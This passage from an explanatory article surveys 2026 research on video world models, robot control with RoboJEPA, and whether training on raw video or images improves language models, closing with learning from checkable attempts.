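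Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs, but the best generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%. A model can score below chance by giving both pictures the same future, because one of the two is then always wrong. Luo and colleagues also counted unclear videos as errors, which makes 25% harder to reach. The best generator reached 31.3% on real scenes, but no model exceeded 5.3% on simulated ones.

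A further test moved the object by equal steps, only one of which changed the outcome. The generators changed their predictions about as often on the other steps as on that one. A vision-language model, which answered in words, changed its answer on 61% of the steps that changed the outcome and 15% of those that didn't, so the pictures contained enough information to tell them apart. When the prompt stated the outcome, the best generator's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so it could usually draw the right outcome but could not work out what it was. This may be because ordinary video almost never shows the same scene twice with the object a few millimetres further along.

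Generators have done better on other tests. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight of them on 40 tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids and other fields, and the best scored 57.76 out of 100.

### Where action data still decides

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, greatly enlarged the second stage. They combined 23 public collections from 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions, over 100 times as many as V-JEPA 2's predictor had used. They kept V-JEPA 2.1 frozen and trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters. On a real arm, they compared these with two models that imitate demonstrations and take instructions in words:

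| Success rate | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST (imitation) | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ (imitation) | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The imitation models did best on the hardest task and worst on simpler ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because the demonstrations mostly show picking things up and placing them, while instructions such as "lift" are rare. A robot trained on demonstrations can therefore become good at the demonstrated tasks without learning the simpler skills they involve. RoboJEPA avoids this problem because it is given a photograph of the goal, but on pick-and-place it succeeded only half as often as π₀.₅. The comparison is loose, since the systems were trained and instructed differently.

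RoboJEPA gained abilities in a regular order as computing increased. In simulation, models learned to move the arm at about 10²⁰ operations, to hold an object while moving at 3 × 10²⁰, and to get around an obstacle at about 10²¹. None could push an object towards a target until about 10²². V-JEPA's surprise scores had also been weakest for contact between objects.

More computing will not help indefinitely, because the models' forecasting error was already close to the minimum that their scaling law predicts for this collection. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more varied robot data. Video pretraining has let models learn more from the same amount of action data, but action data is again limiting progress.

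*V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a robot controller on top of V-JEPA's representations, using only demonstrations of the tasks at hand and no large-scale pretraining on actions. The controller succeeded 50.9% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, more often than GR00T N1.6, which did have such pretraining. Further pretraining on everyday video raised its success rates on two real-world tasks to 75% and 85%, in 20 trials each. However, this pretraining used language instructions as well as video.

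Using a model's forecasts better can also help. *D-JEPA* (2026) adjusts how a world model ranks possible actions. With V-JEPA 2's planner, it raised success on two real robot tasks from 64% to 81%. In seven driving scenes, the average score rose from 57 to 95 out of 100. Seven selected scenes are weak evidence about driving in general, and the experiment did not measure whether video reduced the driving data needed.

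That would require plotting performance against hours of recorded actions instead of the number of labels. Driving companies are well placed to do this because cars record their steering and braking. But LeCun has remarked that billions of hours of such recordings have not produced a car that drives everywhere, which suggests that more action data may not be enough either.

Outsiders can check little of what companies have learned about training on video. Wayve, a British self-driving company, has enlarged its GAIA world models to billions of parameters, but Zholus and colleagues note that no technical details are public for versions after GAIA-2. They also cite Dyna Robotics, which reports a scaling law for a million hours of human and robot video. The law measures how well the model predicts actions, not how often a robot completes a task. LeCun's company AMI is a partial exception because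 its researchers co-wrote the LeVJEPA paper, which describes its method in detail and comes with public code.

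## Adding raw video to language models

Some of the best robot controllers start out as language models. π₀, built by Physical Intelligence, combines Google's open language model Gemma with one network that processes camera images and another that produces movements, as company co-founder Sergey Levine described on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. Models related to π₀ beat RoboJEPA at picking up and placing objects. Text evidently helps machines act in the physical world, but it is less clear whether recordings of that world help them with language and reasoning. This matters because text prediction, the greatest success of learning without labels, is running short of new text, while most online video remains unused.

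### Why text came first

Levine (2025) argues in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* that language models learn a great deal from one simple task because they copy the results of human learning, so their success need not mean that the brain learns in a similar way. Levine calls this copying "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Suppose a story contains the sentence "The glass stood too close to the edge, so she moved it." The writer noticed the glass, foresaw the fall and decided that both were worth mentioning. A network that learns to predict such sentences picks up some of that reasoning without ever seeing a glass.

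A language model can copy what writers learned through experience, but a network that predicts video has to work it out from pixels. Levine thinks this is why video prediction has not produced comparable results. On the podcast, he imagined a camera pointed out of the window. To predict the scene, a network could model how pedestrians behave in crowds, but it could also model the water and ice in the clouds, and it could spend decades on the clouds without getting to the people. In text, writers have already chosen the parts that people care about.

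Dwarkesh Patel, the host, passed on a related explanation from a researcher at Google DeepMind. Language models represent text by its meaning, but they receive images as little more than compressed pixels. The network therefore handles text and images at different levels, and training on images does little to improve its answers to questions about text.

LeCun agrees that text leaves out most of what people learn from experience, but he concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI. He said this in an interview covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), again citing the four-year-old's 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. That figure can't justify "never", because the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner can extract.

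LeCun's better argument is about what machines still cannot do. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most real-world information is much harder to predict. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026), he asks, "But where is my domestic robot?" after listing systems that write code, pass the bar exam and win mathematical olympiads.

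### Theorems but no domestic robot

By late 2026, these systems could solve harder problems than those in olympiads. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast programs can approximate the best answers to many optimisation problems. There is also a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

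These results contradict one part of LeCun's position. He defines intelligence as the ability to do new tasks and solve new problems without training on them, and says that language models lack it. The models had trained on a lot of mathematics, but they could not have trained on the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. IT之家 also mentions a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, which argues that language models cannot replace human genius because they lack its creative leaps. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Unique Games proof. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

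The proofs are less strong evidence against Levine's explanation, although they show that a system that began by copying human thought can go beyond what people have already thought. Levine gave a small example. Dictionaries use the International Phonetic Alphabet to show how single words sound, and hardly anyone writes anything longer in it. Yet a language model can write a whole recipe in it by combining what it learned separately about recipes and the alphabet.

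Text also teaches more about the physical world than LeCun's argument suggests. Neuroscience News' *How AI "Brain States" Decode Reality* describes Brown University research on how language models represent more and less plausible events. When people were evenly split on whether an event such as cleaning a floor with a hat was unlikely or impossible, the probabilities the researchers read from a model's internal state were usually split about evenly too. Levine pointed out that a language model can now guess what will happen if a robot walks past a sign that reads "slippery floor", which no self-driving car could do in 2009.

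Walking on a slippery floor takes more than knowing that it is slippery. The imitation models that Zholus and colleagues tested also build on language models, yet they usually failed even to grasp an object. LeCun is therefore right about the gap between language and physical skill. But the gap cannot show what text alone could achieve, because most leading models now train on images too. It also does not show that training on passive video would close the gap.

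### Text and video from the start

In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues, including LeCun, tested whether text and visual data help or hinder each other. Most models that handle both text and images start from an already trained language model, which makes it hard to tell what the images contributed, so the team started from random weights.

The network processes text and video as one sequence. For text, it predicts the next token. For video, the program mixes a frame's representation with random noise, and the network learns to remove the noise using the preceding frames. The video had one frame per second and no captions or transcripts. Each mixed model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion tokens of other data, while a baseline trained on 520 billion tokens of text alone.

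They measured how well the models predicted new text using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on text and video did slightly better than the baseline on ordinary web text, and slightly worse on a collection of notes that differed more from the training text. Video thus had almost no effect on language, and the model that made the small gain on web text had processed twice as many tokens as the baseline.

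Of all the mixtures, text with captioned web images gave the worst perplexity. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions, whose language differs from ordinary prose. The sets of captions that differed most from the web text were also the most harmful. Yet the model needed captioned images to learn to answer questions about pictures, so these weak labels gave it an ability that raw video did not.

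Another set of runs compared models at an equal computing budget of 10²¹ operations. With a standard network, the mixed model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text and the text-only model 13.6. With a mixture-of-experts network, in which each token uses only a few of many small subnetworks, the mixed model had 12.3 and the text-only model 12.0. The mixed model was better by about 0.03 bits per token with the standard network and worse by about the same amount with the mixture-of-experts network.

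The experiments also bear on the explanation Patel passed on, that images fail to help with text because the network receives them as compressed pixels. If that is right, representations closer to the images' meaning should help more. Tong and colleagues tried compressed pixels, raw pixels and the representations of networks such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. Text perplexity was similar with all of them, and raw pixels did best by a small margin. The choice did matter for answering questions about images and for generating them.

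One likely reason that adding video neither harmed nor helped text performance is that the standard network used partly separate weights for text and images. Compared with fully shared weights, the separation improved text perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1. But weights that process only video can't pass anything they learn directly to text.

Adding text did improve the images a model could generate. Ordinary video also helped the model predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. Training on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation and 50 billion of ordinary video worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation alone. In another test, with 200 billion tokens in total, the model was already competitive when only 1% of them came from navigation.

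### How much more data vision needs

Tong and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a growing computing budget C between a larger model and more data. They fitted the formulas

best model size ∝ Cᵃ and best amount of data ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1,

and found that b was about 0.53 for text and 0.63 for images. The difference looks small, but it compounds. This is what happens when the budget grows a hundredfold:

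| | Model size grows by | Data grow by |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8.7 times | 11 times |
| Images | 5.5 times | 18 times |

The best amount of training data grows faster with model size for images than for text. For a model of size N, it grows as N to the power of about 1.13 for text and 1.70 for images, so the ratio of image data to text data grows roughly as N⁰·⁵⁷. Between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, that ratio rises 51-fold. A developer training a single model on both would have to undertrain it on images or use far more computing than the text requires.

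With a mixture-of-experts network, b was 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images, so by the same arithmetic the ratio would rise only about tenfold. Both figures are extrapolated a long way from small experiments, but they fit Finzi and colleagues' estimate that a token of image or video data contains much less learnable structure than a token of text.

### Video added to a finished language model

Few developers would discard a working language model to start again with video. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) continued training the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, using 7 million YouTube clips. Each clip had 16 frames taken five seconds apart, so the clips cover about 155,000 hours of video if each frame stands for five seconds.

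A vision network turned the frames into visual tokens, and the language model learned to predict the representation of each next token. The loss was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and the actual representation. This stage used no text. The team then trained the model on 3.9 million images with questions or instructions, and did the same with a copy of Qwen3 that had not been trained on the video.

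| Average score | Original Qwen3 | Image instructions only | Video, then image instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four video tests | | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Ten image tests | | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Fourteen text tests | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| BBH, multi-step reasoning | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |

Training on video improved performance on images and video, but both adapted models scored lower on text than the original Qwen3, mostly because training on image instructions weakened its mathematics and reasoning. Video seems to have reduced this loss, since the model trained on it scored 0.9 points higher on text than the model trained without it.

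Even that advantage is doubtful, and the safest reading is that video had no effect on language. Nearly all of the advantage came from three reasoning tests, and the average difference on the other eleven was 0.05 points. On BBH, the advantage was 5.5 points, but Hwang and colleagues found that two rounds of instruction training from the same starting model could differ by 11.7 points.

It isn't clear what the model learned from the video either. The gains appeared within the first 30% of training and then stopped growing. The largest gain, 8.2 points, was on questions about charts, while the score on a test of fine-grained changes over time rose by only 1.5 points. The model seems to have gotten used to visual tokens more than it learned how the world moves. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest repeating the experiment with the frames in random order. If shuffled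 video worked just as well, that would mean the order of events didn't contribute to the gains.

A comparison with labels is more encouraging for raw video. In two other versions, a larger model labeled every frame with a caption, and the language model learned to predict the current frame's caption in one version and the next frame's in the other. Predicting the next caption gave almost the same scores on images and video as predicting visual tokens, and a text score 1.5 points lower. Predicting the current caption gave almost no gain on images. A developer could therefore skip the work of captioning. Human language still had some influence because the vision network, an earlier version of SigLIP 2, had learned from captioned images.

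### Blanking out the pictures

Two studies from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent used still images instead of video and had tighter controls. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and added up to 75 billion tokens of web pages and captions with their images. The models were trained to predict only text. Their average scores on 16 language tests stayed about the same however much image data was added.

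That result holds the amount of text constant and lets the total computing grow. When total computing is fixed instead, adding images slightly harms text prediction. To reach the same text loss as a text-only model, a model trained with the largest share of image data needed 16.9% more computing in total, and one with the smallest share needed 4.7% more. On a fixed computing budget, a model trained with the largest share would therefore predict text about as well as a text-only model trained with 86% of that budget.

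The added data also brought more text, in the captions and pages around the images. To separate the effect of the images from that of the text, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), by the same team, replaced every image token with an identical blank and kept the captions, the order of the data and the length of every example the same. The team tested six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token).

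Blanking out the images changed the loss on ordinary text by no more than 0.13% in either direction, and by less than 0.01% on average. Models with and without images also scored similarly on 15 language tests. Those with images did somewhat better at coding, general understanding and common sense, but the team trained each version only once, so chance may explain these gains. The images did help the models predict the images' own captions, and that benefit grew with more computing power.

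Spatial reasoning is the exception. The team asked questions in words alone, such as where someone ends up after a series of turns or how to build a tower from loose blocks. The largest model averaged 44.3% after training with images and 39.9% after training with blanks. The July study had found a similar advantage on mazes and maps described in text. These results are the best evidence from these experiments that a model can learn something from pictures and later use it without them.

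But most of the improvement came from text and scale. Between the smallest and the largest model, accuracy rose from 15.1% to 39.9% with blanks and from 15.4% to 44.3% with images. For the second- and third-largest models, images added only about 1.2 points.

The model trained with images solved 27.6% of the tower puzzles, and the one trained with blanks solved 21.0%. The model trained with blanks often failed because its plan followed the rules but stopped before the tower was finished. The model trained with images left fewer towers unfinished, but its plans broke a rule about twice as often, 882 times against 427. Many of its failed plans required the robot to lift a block that had another on top, sometimes one that the plan itself had just put there. The images seem to have taught the model more about what a finished tower looks like than about how blocks behave when moved.

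Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 hypothesis from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that models trained on different kinds of data develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable. If so, text may already give a model much of the structure it could find in pictures, which could explain why pictures add so little to a model that has read billions of words. The near-zero effects fit this idea but don't confirm it, because the models were small and image data never made up more than about half of their training data.

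### Learning from checkable attempts

The systems behind the new proofs learn from more than predicting text. Developers also train leading models on the models' own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the program can be Lean, or it can compare the model's final answer with a known one. For programming, it can run a set of tests on the code.

In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

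This differs from supervised learning because nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy, and from passive observation because the model produces the data itself. Somebody still has to supply the problem and the checker.

In LeCun's cake analogy, this is the cherry. A checker that accepts a quarter of all attempts supplies only about 0.8 bits per attempt, even though an attempt may be thousands of tokens long. That can be enough because the pretrained model already produces useful steps some of the time, and practice only has to make them more frequent. If all eight attempts fail, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but one that solves it 0.1% of the time has only a 0.8% chance. Practice therefore depends on good pretraining and cannot replace it.

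Where a checker exists, a developer can therefore spend money on problems and tests instead of labelled answers. The value of any pretraining data, including video, then depends on whether it makes a model's first success more likely. Average scores on language tests taken before any practice may not show this. The four experiments had no practice stage and used at most 3 billion active parameters, so their near-zero effects on language do not rule out a benefit later in training. A researcher could test for one by training two models, one with video and one without, giving both the same practice on spatial or physical problems, and comparing how quickly they improve.

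Checking is much harder in the physical world. A program can test thousands of solutions at once, whereas a robot that needs a minute for each attempt would take nearly two years to make a million. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Levine noted that a child can learn to wash dishes by occasionally breaking one, but nobody would teach a child to drive that way. He would like robots to learn by doing useful work, so that the work pays for the data. Zahavy proposes letting AI systems practise in simulated worlds, where attempts would be quick and safe but would teach only as much physics as the simulator contains.

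Levine also suspects that the order of training matters. You will learn more from a year of watching sports recordings if you know beforehand that you will have to play tennis, because you can study the players' strokes. For the same reason, he expects a model that already controls a robot to learn more from web video, and he says that adding web data to robot training already helps robots cope with new situations. Tong and colleagues mixed all their data from the start, and Hwang and colleagues added video to a model that had never controlled anything, so neither experiment tests this idea.
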